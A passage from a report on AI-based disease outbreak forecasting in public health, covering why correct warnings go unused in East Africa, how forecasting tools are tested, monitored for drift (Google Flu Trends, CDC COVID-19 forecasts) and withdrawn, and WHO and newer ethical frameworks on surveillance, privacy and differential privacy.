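| **Kenya (21)** | 95% | 43% | 57% |
| **Uganda (16)** | 75% | 56% | 25% |
| **Somalia (14)** | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| **Ethiopia (12)** | 58% | 17% | not reported |

The gap between the first two columns is the most useful result. About three-quarters of those interviewed used climate data in connection with disease risk, but only 38% said their workplace used climate or disease data in making decisions. The exact figures deserve little weight because the groups were small and some people did not answer every question. The researchers also chose participants for their expertise, so the average health office probably uses these data less.

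In Kasese, a rural district in Uganda, participants said that the district health office had not used the weather forecasts it received. Some of them thought ENSO, the abbreviation for the El Niño climate cycle, was a political term. A better dengue or malaria model would not help such a district until someone explained what the forecast meant for it.

When asked what would keep a new tool from lasting, 23 of the 63 participants named cost, 16 named a lack of technical skills or support, and nine named poor internet access. Eight mentioned training, and seven mentioned who would own or host the tool. Only three mentioned a lack of political support. One Ethiopian participant pointed out that running costs continue after the project that paid for the tool ends, and that staff turnover makes continuous training necessary.

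Some participants described warnings that had led to action. A Kenyan participant had helped a county vaccinate livestock against Rift Valley fever before heavy rain was due, and reported that the impact was minimal. Without a similar county that did not vaccinate, nobody can tell how much the vaccination helped. In contrast, a Ugandan participant said that in 2017, news of suspected bird flu got out before the laboratory had finished its analysis, and other countries banned Ugandan poultry. The strain turned out not to be highly dangerous to people.

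Users also wanted information that many models don't provide. They most often preferred one to three months' notice, and most wanted forecasts for districts or smaller areas. One Kenyan official wanted to know how large an outbreak might be, not just that one was likely, to judge how much effort to put into preparing. A correct warning can therefore still be too vague for an agency to justify a budget request.

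### Where a correct warning gets lost

Mitra and colleagues propose four conditions for using AI in disease surveillance in low- and middle-income countries. The data must represent the population well enough to support the conclusions, and poorer regions must have fair access to infrastructure. Health data need privacy protection and clear accountability, and institutions need the capacity to act and the public's trust. The list is a sensible guide to what an agency should check beyond the model, but it comes from a literature review and can't show which condition fails most often.

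None of the studies described here tracked correct warnings to find the stage at which each failed to lead to action. The available evidence points most strongly to shortages of money and staff. People in the Horn of Africa most often named cost and skills as barriers, and 13 of the 14 people interviewed in Somalia described a shortage of money for disease preparedness. In Mexico, the two districts with outbreaks had weak routine mosquito control before any alarm. An alarm can prompt such a district to do more mosquito control but doesn't provide the workers to do it. Eva, in contrast, was used where tests and staff were already in place at the border.

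Officials seem to fail to use their authority more often than they lack it. Many Brazilian governors did not declare an emergency, although they had the power to do so and a declaration would have brought in more money. In the Horn of Africa, 56% of those interviewed said that decisions were made centrally, and focus groups in Uganda described delays before decisions reached the districts that had to carry them out. Pre-agreed triggers could shorten delays in both making decisions and carrying them out, because the decision and the funding would be settled in advance. But the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Anticipatory action for climate sensitive infectious diseases* found no such triggers in operation for these diseases in East Africa, partly because health and disaster agencies coordinate too little.

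Trust is the hardest of the four to judge because none of these evaluations measured it. Most of the people in the Horn of Africa who did not use models were willing to if the models were accurate, validated and based on local data, which suggests caution more than hostility. Distrust may become a bigger obstacle once an agency has money to spend on warnings, because false alarms would then visibly waste money.

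An agency can find out where its response to warnings is slowest, at little expense, by recording when the responsible official saw each warning, when someone made a decision, when the money arrived and when the first team reached the area. If a dozen correct warnings each had a three-week delay between the decision and the money, the agency should fix its payment procedure before it buys a more accurate model.

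## How systems are tested, monitored and withdrawn

An agency that responds promptly to every warning will still waste money if the forecasts are wrong. A model that was accurate when the agency adopted it can become unreliable as the disease or the reporting changes. The agency therefore has to test the model before relying on it, keep scoring it afterwards and decide in advance when to stop using it.

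### A six-phase lifecycle

In April 2026, Campbell and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Outbreak Response Innovation proposed a framework for testing, monitoring and withdrawing decision-support tools. It has six phases and describes tasks more than documents, so the last column of the table lists records an agency could keep from each phase.

| Phase | Main tasks | What the agency would produce |
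|---|---|---|
| **1. Define the problem** | Identify the decision, the users and the cost of a wrong decision | A short statement of need, signed by the official who will decide |
| **2. Build and validate** | Use representative data, compare accuracy across areas and groups, and get an independent review | A test report with results for each area and a list of known limits |
| **3. Integrate and test** | Fit the tool into existing software, train users, and set rules for checking and overriding it | A written protocol and the record of an exercise |
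| **4. Use in an emergency** | Give officials forecasts with their uncertainty, after experts have checked them | A dated file of every forecast and every expert's comments |
| **5. Monitor and adapt** | Compare forecasts with outcomes and adjust the model | A regular scorecard and a log of changes |
| **6. Review afterwards** | Find out what helped, what failed and what side effects there were | A report that recommends keeping, changing or retiring the tool |

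The statement from the first phase determines what counts as failure later. If the decision is when to open extra intensive-care beds, a forecast that is 5% too low may do no harm, while one that predicts the peak two weeks too late could leave patients without a bed.

Campbell and colleagues illustrate the phases with a state health department that wants to forecast hospital bed needs two to four weeks ahead during influenza season. Its data scientists test the model on past seasons excluded from the training data, and check the results by age group and for urban and rural areas. When the model forecasts a shortage of intensive-care beds in the north, officials transfer patients and send mobile medical units. The severe new strain described earlier appears later in the season, and reviewers catch the model's underestimate within 48 hours.

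The department, the season and the strain are invented. The example illustrates the framework but doesn't test it, so the 48-hour figure isn't evidence of how quickly real reviewers would notice. It also seems optimistic, because nobody can score a two-week forecast until two weeks have passed. The reviewers would have to learn about the strain's severity some other way, such as from hospital doctors.

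Experts can make the same mistake as a model. According to CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the agency's experts considered it most likely that influenza would peak no higher than it had the year before. The season turned out to be the first high-severity one since 2017–18. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* puts the peak at more than 50,000 hospital admissions a week, compared with fewer than 25,000 the year before. The experts made their assessment before the season, which is harder than checking a forecast during it, but their error shows that human review doesn't guarantee an early correction.

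### Four tests before full use

An agency can test a system in four steps, each closer to real use than the last. It first tests the system on past data, then runs it silently alongside current practice, then holds a tabletop exercise, and finally lets a few districts act on the forecasts.

Testing a model on past data takes few resources and covers many seasons at once, so it can quickly rule out a poor model and show where a model's errors are largest. But it can make a model look too good if the records include later corrections, as in Google's retrospective COVID-19 test. It also reveals little about how a model will perform in a season unlike the earlier ones. In *Forecasting Influenza with the Long Short-Term Memory Model*, a neural network had the smallest errors of the individual models in 2023–24 but still missed the peak. The researchers suspect that the previous season's data,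 which they used for training, were a poor guide.

In a silent run, the software makes real forecasts on schedule, but nobody acts on them. This shows how the system handles late data and software faults. FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, is a public version of this test. Influpaint's results there show why one season isn't enough. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, an early version of this image-style influenza model came 9th of 17 in 2022–23, partly because its forecasts did not connect smoothly to the observed weeks. It came 24th of 27 the next year on the weighted interval score, but was among the top models in 2024–25. The developers improved the method over this period, so the three results belong to different versions.

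Forecasting models can also change within a season. Delphi (2025) lists three changes to its influenza forecasts between late November 2024 and mid-January 2025. An agency should record which version produced each forecast, or it may approve a version that it has tested for only a few weeks.

A silent run also has to last long enough to include some outbreaks. Suppose ten districts run a system for a year, and 12 of the 120 district-months (10%) are high-risk. If the system flags ten of those 12, its measured sensitivity is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 95%. The interval would be wider if the districts had their outbreaks at the same time.

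In a tabletop exercise, staff work through an invented outbreak using the system's real screens. The organisers might show a forecast based on only half the clinics and see whether anyone asks about the other half, or announce that the director can't be reached. The exercise can reveal confusing screens and gaps in authority, but not whether the model is accurate. Staff who know it is an exercise may also check more carefully than they would when busy with routine work.

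Limited live use shows whether forecasts change decisions and how much work they create. A few districts act on the forecasts, starting with cheap measures such as extra testing, while the others continue as before. Campbell and colleagues recommend comparing decisions made with and without AI where possible. The comparison is fairer if the agency randomly chooses which districts go first. A handful of districts will rarely show a fall in illness, but they can show whether teams went out earlier.

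### Google Flu Trends and model drift

A system that passes all four tests can still fail later through model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when the disease, the population or the reporting changes after the model is built. The best-known case in public health is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008. It estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, up to two weeks before the official figures came out.

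Copeland, Romano and colleagues, in *Google Disease Trends*, explain how it worked. Google searched about 50 million search terms for those whose popularity had followed CDC's figures most closely in the past. It added up the share of all searches that used these terms and put the result into a simple regression:

Estimated share of visits = a + b × share of searches

The values of a and b came from past seasons. If a news story doubled the number of people searching for flu symptoms, the estimate rose as if more people were ill.

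*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the first version of Google Flu Trends did not detect the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic. Google updated the model that September, and its errors were usually small for the next three years. The table shows what happened in the winter of 2012–13. The last column is a naive estimate that repeats the CDC's figure from two weeks before.

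| Week starting | CDC | Google Flu Trends | CDC two weeks before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **23 December 2012** | 6.07% | 7.90% | – |
| **30 December 2012** | 4.65% | 8.62% | – |
| **6 January 2013** | 4.33% | 10.11% | 6.07% |
| **13 January 2013** | 4.52% | 10.56% | 4.65% |
| **20 January 2013** | 4.22% | 9.41% | 4.33% |

At its worst, Google's estimate was 2.3 times the official figure. Over the last three weeks in the table, it was off by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and the naive estimate by 0.7. CDC may have revised its figures slightly since that January, but the gap was just as obvious at the time. *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013) showed a gap of 6.3 points using public data available on 26 January.

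Google concluded that heavy news coverage had led worried people to search for flu. Changes to Google's search page, such as suggesting related searches, may also have increased flu searches.

The error lasted for weeks because the model did not use the official figures during the season. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, explains that Google used CDC data only to train the model and evaluated the model after the season ended. Google had a filter for sudden jumps in searches, but it was designed to catch spikes that lasted a few days and missed a surge that lasted all season. Stefansen says Google retrained the model once a year, but Copeland and colleagues write that Google skipped annual updates because the 2009 version had performed well.

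An earlier warning came in the first week of 2012, when the estimate was 2.86% and the official figure was 1.74%. The gap was only about one percentage point, but the estimate was 64% too high. A rule based on relative error might have prompted a review a year before the large failure.

Retraining alone would not have solved the problem. When Google later retrained the same model on data up to 2012, the model's estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, still far above the official 4.52%. A different regression method lowered the estimate to 5.82%.

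Using recent official figures might have helped more. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) used a random forest to correct each Google estimate with the official figures and Google's estimates from the preceding weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than CDC's own first, incomplete figures, so the search data were useful, but only when combined with official figures. The test was retrospective, but it used the official figures available at the time.

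For the 2014–15 flu season, Google updated its Flu Trends model with official data as the season went on. Kandula and Shaman found this final version was not much better than earlier ones. Google stopped publishing its estimates in August 2015, as it announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015).

Forecasters now usually use the latest official counts, state their uncertainty and publicly compare their forecasts with a naive one. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), only 6 of 23 models beat a naive forecast of "no change" in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second.

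CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* describes a case of drift in a model that relied on COVID-19 hospitalisations estimated from emergency department visits. In recent months, these estimates had diverged from the numbers that hospitals reported. CDC noticed because it had both series, and it recalibrated the model to the reported numbers. The projections changed little, so the drift had probably done little harm.

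### When reported cases stand in for illness

Comparing forecasts with official figures works only if the figures are right. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts will fall ill with dengue next month. Eastern clinics report 80 of every 100 cases, and western clinics report 30. A model trained on past reports therefore forecasts 80 cases in the east and 30 in the west. If the threshold for spraying is 70 forecast cases, the spray teams go only to the east, although the risk is the same in both districts.

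Both forecasts match the reported counts exactly, so the usual measures show no error. The response can then increase the inequality. If the eastern district also receives extra tests and its clinics start to report 90% of cases, its next forecast rises to 90, while the western district's stays at 30.

Basing each district's threshold on its own past counts solves part of the problem, because a district that always reports few cases will also have a low threshold. It doesn't help if reporting collapses during an outbreak, or if the director divides one stock of insecticide according to the number of forecast cases.

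In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that a commercial algorithm used in the US to predict patients' health risks was biased against Black patients. Campbell and colleagues explain that it used health care costs as a proxy for health, but the US health system spends less on Black patients, who are also less likely to seek and obtain care. An algorithm could therefore predict costs well and still underestimate how ill these patients were. Reported dengue cases are a similar proxy for illness.

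Recent evaluations of outbreak models show that error differs mainly between large and small places. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts and found that most teams' models did worse in small counties than in large ones, relative to a naive forecast. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* found the same general pattern for influenza, with better results in places like Texas and California than in Alaska and Puerto Rico. Chance is part of the reason, since one infected household changes a small county's count proportionally much more than a large one's. In both evaluations, the ensemble's accuracy varied less between places than most single models' accuracy did, which is another reason to combine models.

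These studies compared forecasts with reported counts, so they could not have detected the problem in the two-district example. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* cites evidence that missing records reduce accuracy most for groups with less access to care. That evidence comes from patient records, not from a test of an outbreak model. It makes the same problem likely in outbreak forecasts but doesn't show how large it would be.

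An agency can look for under-reporting with data that don't depend on the number of reports. If 40% of dengue tests are positive in the west and 10% in the east, the western clinics are probably missing more cases. A household survey could estimate the share of cases they report. If they report 30 cases and the true share is 30%, there are 100 cases. An agency that believes the share is 50% would estimate only 60 and still issue no alert. It should therefore show a range instead of a single corrected figure.

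It also helps to show how complete the data are. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) listed 26 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico as places where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week, and warned that this could affect the forecasts. A dengue officer who sees "30 cases forecast, 12 of 40 clinics reporting" is less likely to read the low number as good news.

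### What to monitor

*Predicting pandemics, predicting people* recommends setting thresholds in advance for retraining, suspending or replacing a system. The values below are untested examples for a district dengue system with weekly forecasts. An agency should choose its own values, ideally during the silent run.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Investigate and perhaps retrain | Suspend automatic alerts |
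|---|---|---|---|
| **Error against a naive forecast** | The model's average error divided by that of "no change" | Above 1 for eight weeks | Above 1.5 for eight weeks |
| **Interval coverage** | Share of later counts inside the 90% interval | 80% or less over 40 forecasts | 60% or less over 40 forecasts |
| **Missed events by area** | Outbreaks without an alert divided by all outbreaks, for each group of districts | One group's share is twice another's | Any group's share exceeds half |
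| **Override rate** | Share of alerts that reviewers reject or change | Doubles within a month, or stays at zero for a month | Reviewers reject most alerts for a month |

The agency should calculate the first measure using only the information available when the model made its forecast. In a dengue system that forecasts a month ahead, "no change" means the latest count available at that point, not the count from the week before the outcome.

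Well-calibrated 90% intervals should miss about four of 40 outcomes. If the misses were independent, the chance of eight or more would be about 4%. Forecasts for neighbouring districts often miss together, so eight misses are a reason to investigate but not proof of a fault. Influpaint's 90% intervals contained only 71.7% of outcomes in 2023–24, which would have prompted an investigation under these rules.

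Coverage can also be too high. In New Zealand's 2025 forecasts, the 95% intervals contained 99.6% of the influenza data, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). Intervals that contain nearly all the data may be too wide to help anyone plan beds. Good average coverage can also hide poor coverage when forecasts matter most. In the 2023–24 FluSight season, coverage was lowest around the peak in hospital admissions, so an agency should calculate it separately for weeks of rapid change.

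To count missed outbreaks, the agency needs a list of outbreaks from another source, such as laboratory records or later field investigations. If it counts only outbreaks in the reported data, the western district in the example may appear to have had none. Many districts have few outbreaks in a year, so the agency will have to group similar ones. Even then, it can learn little from the miss rate in a group with four outbreaks and two misses, so the agency should look into each miss before changing the model.

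A rising override rate may be the first sign of drift, because a reviewer can reject an implausible forecast the day it is issued. Scoring a forecast for a week that starts a month later may take seven weeks, because the agency has to wait for that week to end and for late reports to arrive. An override rate of zero may mean that nobody is checking the forecasts. Campbell and colleagues also recommend a channel for reporting suspected AI errors and harm, like those in hospitals, which would catch problems that these measures miss.

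### Retraining, suspension and withdrawal

Retraining makes sense when the agency knows what has changed and has enough new data to represent it. If clinics switched to a more sensitive dengue test in May, a model trained only on earlier counts will probably forecast too few cases, and a few months of new data may correct this. The agency should treat the retrained model as a new version, test it again on past data, and compare its live forecasts with the old model's before using them for decisions.

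An ensemble can adapt without retraining by giving more weight to the models that have recently been most accurate. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* found that several weighted ensembles forecast national influenza admissions in 2023–24 better than an unweighted one. Lopez and colleagues found no such advantage for COVID-19 cases. Recent accuracy may be a poor guide when an epidemic is about to change direction.

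Suspension is appropriate when the cause is unclear or the model can't yet represent a change. Some modelling groups in California paused their COVID-19 forecasts to recalibrate them for the Omicron variant, according to *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*. The resulting gaps made the forecasts harder to evaluate later. An agency can avoid this by continuing to produce and score the forecasts while withholding them from decision-makers.

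*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* records that CDC stopped publishing its COVID-19 case forecasts on 22 December 2021 because of their low reliability. CDC had begun posting them in August 2020. That November, as the winter wave began, the ensemble forecast's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the reported state counts, even one week ahead. Coverage fell again during later waves. For the last forecasts, posted in December 2021, the counts in most places fell outside the intervals at every forecast horizon.

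Its staff had evaluated the forecasts in real time, so they knew about the problem long before the withdrawal. The 13-month gap was much longer than the 48 hours in the invented influenza example, though publishing a correction is quicker than deciding to end a service. The organisation also had a reasonable defence, because Lopez and colleagues found that the ensemble scored better than the naive forecast in every phase of the epidemic. A rule based only on that comparison would have kept the forecasts, while the coverage rule in the table would have suspended them in the first winter.

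Which rule is better depends on what officials would use instead and how they use the forecast. If they would otherwise assume that next week will be like this week, even an overconfident ensemble might help them. But if they trust the intervals and prepare for nothing above the upper end, hospitals could run short of beds when cases surge. CDC could have published wider intervals during periods of rapid change, though this would have made the forecasts less precise. Lopez and colleagues advise using case forecasts only alongside other indicators.

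An agency can also withdraw one output and keep the rest. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were generally more reliable than forecasts of cases, so poor case forecasts did not justify withdrawing both.

A replacement may need time to become as good as the system it replaces. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to forecast more accurately, though this may be partly because weaker teams dropped out. The agency should keep the old system running until the new one has matched it for at least one full season, unless the old system is doing harm.

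## Ethical safeguards proposed for AI in public health

A dengue model that passes every accuracy test can still do harm if the agency running it collects more personal data than it needs, gives patients' addresses to the police, or overlooks villages that rarely appear in its records. WHO has published three sets of guidance on such harms. The guidance doesn't bind governments, but it influences what ministries ask of their staff and suppliers.

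### What WHO has asked for

WHO (2017) begins its guidelines on surveillance ethics with a duty to act. A government that doesn't monitor disease can't protect people's health or find out which groups are worst off, so too little surveillance is also an ethical failure. The 17 guidelines then set limits, which WHO's *Annex 4. Ethical considerations in public health surveillance* summarises. Agencies should collect data only for a legitimate public health purpose, look for possible harm before and during surveillance, and keep identifiable data secure. They should not share personal data with bodies likely to use them against individuals.

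The guidelines don't always require consent. Under them, people have a duty to contribute their data when an agency needs a complete dataset and has protections in place. This is mainly because the remaining records may be biased if some patients opt out, and nobody can tell by how much.

Almost every country has committees that review the ethics of research, but public health surveillance doesn't count as research and has had no routine ethics review. WHO asks governments to set up independent oversight of surveillance but doesn't prescribe its form, and warns that it should not obstruct public health work. The guidelines also leave terms such as "legitimate public health purpose" undefined, because WHO sees local agreement on their meaning as part of the ethical work. Leaving these terms open makes the guidelines adaptable but hard to enforce, since a ministry can call almost any purpose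 legitimate.

Under the guidelines, the imagined dengue unit would need a written statement of purpose and a named reviewer for every new use of the data. Suppose the housing department asks for patients' addresses to fine households with open water drums. The reviewer should refuse, because the department would use the data against individuals. Patients who feared a fine might also stop going to the clinic, which would make the case counts less reliable.

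In 2021, WHO added six principles for AI in health, which a group of 20 experts had drawn up. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, approved the same text under the title *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The table gives an example of what each principle could change in the dengue unit.

| Principle | Possible change in the dengue unit |
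|---|---|
| **Protect human autonomy** | The officer can override an alert, and the director decides whether to spray. |
| **Promote well-being, safety and the public interest** | Before warning a village that has no clinic, the unit arranges care for people who fall ill there. |
| **Ensure transparency and explainability** | The unit publishes its reasons for adopting the model, the model's known limits and the plan for evaluating it. |
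| **Foster responsibility and accountability** | Residents know where to complain about a harmful decision and can receive compensation. |
| **Ensure inclusiveness and equity** | Residents of remote villages help to design the system, and staff check its errors there separately. |
| **Promote responsive and sustainable AI** | Staff keep assessing the model in use and choose software that doesn't waste energy. |

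Most of these changes need staff time more than money. Compensation is the exception, because a district unit probably has neither the budget nor the legal power to pay it. The principles can also conflict. The guidance notes that a fully explainable algorithm may be less accurate. In its discussion of clinical care, it suggests that explaining how a system was validated may matter more than explaining how it reaches each judgement. The same is probably true for a dengue officer, who can do more with a table of the system's past errors in each district than with a ranking of variables.

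WHO's discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) is more specific about procedure. It recommends a structured appraisal before an agency uses a tool, with three possible parts: a readiness score that rates the technology's maturity, an algorithmic impact assessment that examines possible harm to people and society, and a pilot project that shows how the tool works in practice. For the dengue unit, the impact assessment might show that a third of the villages have no clinic that reports cases. The unit could arrange another source of information for those villages before the pilot begins.

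The paper also calls for "human-in-the-loop decision gateways" but doesn't define them. The term could reasonably mean points where the software stops until a named person approves the next step, such as sending out spray teams. Without a definition, an agency could claim to have a gateway because someone clicks "OK" on every alert.

Another recommendation is to have people from several fields, such as sociology, anthropology, psychology and ethics, interpret AI output in its local context. A district of half a million people is unlikely to employ an anthropologist, and no panel could meet within the 48 hours between an alert and a decision. A provincial panel that reviewed the model and a sample of past decisions every few months would be more realistic.

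WHO also warns of "epistemic injustice", which generally means discounting what people know because of who they are. AI systems can do this by favouring numerical data from powerful institutions over lived experience, local expertise and Indigenous knowledge. In the dengue example, the model had no data on the water cuts, but affected families had known about them for a month. The unit could phone a volunteer in each neighbourhood every week and show their reports next to the forecast. Residents can also be wrong about the cause of an illness, so the officer should check their reports as carefully as the model's output.

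### Predicting outbreaks and predicting people

WHO's advice covers many kinds of AI. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, a review by researchers in Mogadishu, focuses on the distinction between forecasting a disease in a population and predicting what individuals will do or become.

Traditional surveillance counts events such as dengue cases. AI can also link separate datasets and infer things that people never told a health agency, such as where they sleep or whether they are likely to follow medical advice. The review argues that the ethical risk rises as an agency moves from observing people to inferring, predicting and classifying, and finally to intervening, because each step gives the agency more power to sort people. Accuracy alone therefore can't justify a system, and persistent profiling of individuals may become harder to justify even as predictions improve.

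The guidance republished by ITU describes a 2017 agreement between the Argentine province of Salta and Microsoft to use AI to predict which adolescents would become pregnant. Supporters claimed the system's predictions were 86% accurate. Local experts found that the test data were almost identical to the training data. The survey had also recorded whether the adolescents were pregnant at the time, so its data were of little use for predicting later pregnancies. Neither the adolescents nor their parents had consented to the predictions. Better data could have fixed the first two problems, but even a perfectly accurate model would have given officials sensitive predictions about girls who had not consented to them.

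The review makes exceptions for some predictions about individuals. Contact tracing, exposure notification (telling people they have been near an infected person) and targeted vaccination all require an agency to judge who is at risk. These measures can be acceptable if they are narrow, based on evidence and directly linked to prevention, and if the agency limits how it uses the data.

These exceptions show that the boundary is not simply between groups and individuals. When the dengue unit sends a team to spray around a confirmed patient's home, it uses that person's address to protect the household and its neighbours. If the unit instead scored how likely each household was to refuse an inspection, it would be predicting behaviour, and someone could use the scores to punish people who had done nothing. Predictions about groups can also do harm. If a public map marks a neighbourhood as high-risk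 all season, employers may turn away its residents.

Similarly, WHO (2026), whose rules appear to be for its own staff, allows AI for outbreak detection but not for tracking individuals without their consent. This seems to conflict with the 2017 guidelines, under which agencies sometimes don't need consent. The two are compatible if "tracking" means following a person's movements and the older rule covers reports of a diagnosis. An agency that wants to combine movement data with diagnosis reports would have to decide which rule applies.

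### Four tests applied to two kinds of data

The review proposes several tests for AI surveillance, including necessity, proportionality, purpose limitation and data minimisation. Suppose the dengue unit is considering two data sources: weekly case counts for each district, combined with weather records, and the location history of every resident's mobile phone. The phone data are attractive because the mosquito that spreads dengue bites mainly by day, when many people are away from home, so spraying around a patient's home may miss the place where the patient caught the disease.

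Necessity means that the agency can't adequately achieve its aim with less data or a less intrusive method. The case counts easily meet this test, since no one can monitor dengue without them. But the review also calls for evidence that AI improves on conventional surveillance, so a model that does no better than the seasonal average would fail even though it doesn't threaten anyone's privacy. For the phone data, the unit would first have to show that simpler methods don't work, such as asking patients where they spent their days before falling ill. These interviews would take 15 hours a week if there were 90 patients a week and each interview took ten minutes.

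Proportionality requires that the likelihood and severity of the harm the agency wants to prevent justify the intrusion. District totals reveal very little about anyone. Using the phone data would expose half a million people to prevent some of the 90 dengue cases forecast for one week. If better-targeted spraying prevented a third of those cases, the unit would be tracking nearly 17,000 people for each case prevented. Most dengue infections are mild, so this is hard to defend. Following the contacts of one Ebola patient for three weeks is much easier to defend, because it affects few people and the disease kills many of those it infects. The review likewise favors targeted, time-limited or aggregated data over blanket monitoring.

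Purpose limitation requires the agency to state what the data are for and to rule out other uses. An insurer could use even district case counts to charge more in some areas. Using phone data for public health is already a change of purpose, because the telephone company collected them to run its network and its customers never expected the health department to see them. Further uses may follow, and ITU's edition of the guidance gives an example from Singapore. The government there had promised that criminal investigators would not get data from its COVID-19 contact-tracing app, but it admitted in early 2021 that they could. Legislation introduced that February limited such access to the most serious crimes, such as murder and terrorism. Deleting data after a few weeks is therefore stronger protection than a promise, because no later government can find a new use for them.

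Data minimisation means collecting only what the stated purpose requires. The forecasting model needs a weekly total for each district, not names or dates of birth. The spray teams need addresses, which the unit can keep in a separate list and delete after the visits. If the unit could ever justify using phone data, it would need only the neighbourhoods where consenting patients spent their days in the two weeks before they fell ill.

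This last test can conflict with fairness, because the unit needs to know who is a migrant or poor to check whether the model misses more outbreaks in those groups. The review asks for both minimal data and separate checks of each group, and recommends weighing usefulness against privacy case by case. One solution is to survey a sample of households once instead of permanently recording every patient's income or origin.

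### How privacy protections can hide small outbreaks

Removing names doesn't always make data anonymous. ITU's edition of the guidance describes a lawsuit over hundreds of thousands of patient records that the University of Chicago had shared with Google after removing the names but not the dates of treatment. A patient argued that Google could identify people by matching the records with other data, such as locations from Google Maps. A judge dismissed the case in 2020, partly because the patient had not shown any damage, and largely did not address whether Google could have identified anyone.

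Agencies can better protect people by changing the figures they release. Aggregation combines records into totals for a larger area or a longer period. Suppression hides small counts, for example any number from 1 to 4. A third method adds random noise, which makes the released number slightly too high or too low. The table shows how each method would change the reported figures for an outbreak in a hypothetical village of 1,000 people, where cases double every week. The rest of the district has a steady 70 cases a week. The noisy counts are one possible result.

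| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True count in the village** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **Aggregation: district total** | 71 | 72 | 74 | 78 |
| **Suppression: counts from 1 to 4 hidden** | hidden | hidden | hidden | 8 |
| **Noise: village count with random error** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The district total rises by only 10% while the village's count rises eightfold, so an officer who saw only the total would probably notice nothing. Suppression hides the outbreak for three weeks. It can also distort the total if software treats a hidden count as zero. Twenty villages with three cases each would then add nothing to the total instead of 60 cases. The agency may also have to hide a second village's count, because otherwise anyone could work out the missing number by subtracting the other counts from the district total.

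With noise, an agency can state exactly how much protection it gives. The usual standard is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect what the agency releases. For every possible set of results, it requires:

Probability with the person's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. If each patient appears in only one count, the agency can meet the standard by adding random noise to each count. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and its typical size (standard deviation) is √2/ε. At ε = 0.5, this is about 2.8 cases, which is 3% of a district count of 90 but 94% of a village count of 3.

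The noise also produces false alarms. At the same setting, a village with no cases has a 4% chance of appearing to have at least five. In a province with 200 such villages, about eight would seem to have an outbreak each week. The same amount of noise has little effect on a city's figures, so residents of small communities bear most of the burden of protecting privacy. Their forecasts may already be less accurate because few of their cases are recorded.

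An agency can avoid much of this loss by letting its own staff use exact figures and protecting only the ones it publishes. The dengue officer would see exact village counts in a secure system, while the public map showed district totals. This fits the 2017 guidelines, which allow agencies to collect even names when there is good reason. If an outside company supplies the model, the agency can run it on its own computers instead of sending the data out. An alert for a village of 1,000 people would still reveal that someone there was ill, but not who. The unit could ask residents in advance whether they would accept this in return for an earlier warning.

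### What newer frameworks add

Many newer frameworks restate WHO's principles and add to them. In *Beyond explainability*, Sona, Sanjith and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for generative AI, which writes text such as outbreak summaries. It is called TRUST-GPH, short for Trustworthy Use of Generative AI for Public Health Intelligence. They mainly argue that developers rely too much on making AI explainable, because an explanation does not make a wrong answer correct. For example, a language model could invent a case count and give a convincing account of where it came from.

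TRUST-GPH has six parts, several of which match WHO's principles, but it is more specific about audits. It says that independent auditors with no conflict of interest should examine a system before use, during use and after every modification, and that the triggers for changing or suspending it should be set in advance. Sona and colleagues also want health agencies to have the authority to reject a tool however well it performs. For example, the dengue unit could refuse an accurate program that scores households by their likely behaviour, even if the ministry had already paid for it.

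The framework is less helpful on liability. It recommends redress when a system causes harm and clear responsibilities among developers, agencies and regulators, but it doesn't set out how to divide those responsibilities. For example, a language model might turn 12 cases into 120 in a summary, the officer might miss the mistake, and the director might then send the only spray team to the wrong town. The company, the officer and the ministry that set the officer's workload could all share the blame. The unit would need to settle how to divide responsibility in advance, in its contract with the company.

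Campbell and colleagues go further than WHO on community involvement. WHO's 2017 guidelines ask agencies to take communities' values and concerns into account, but a ministry can consult communities and then ignore what they say. Campbell and colleagues propose paid advisory boards made up of people from historically marginalised groups, with the power to make decisions. They also want minimum performance standards for every group, so that good results in a city can't make up for poor ones in remote villages. A board with this power could delay or block a useful system, and the agency would have to decide in advance which decisions the board makes.

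### What anyone has tested

The newer proposals come with little evidence that they work. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* is a short review with no new data, and Sona and colleagues leave tests of TRUST-GPH to future research. WHO calls the frameworks and standards its discussion paper draws on illustrative rather than prescriptive. None of the three works reports a trial comparing agencies with and without its safeguards, or an audit of agencies that had adopted them.

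Campbell and colleagues cite cross-country studies that found only weak or inconsistent links between people's health and measures of good governance, such as the rule of law and government transparency, after allowing for other factors. They see a similar risk for AI, since an agency can have ethical guidelines and an oversight board while its staff still lack good data, training or time.

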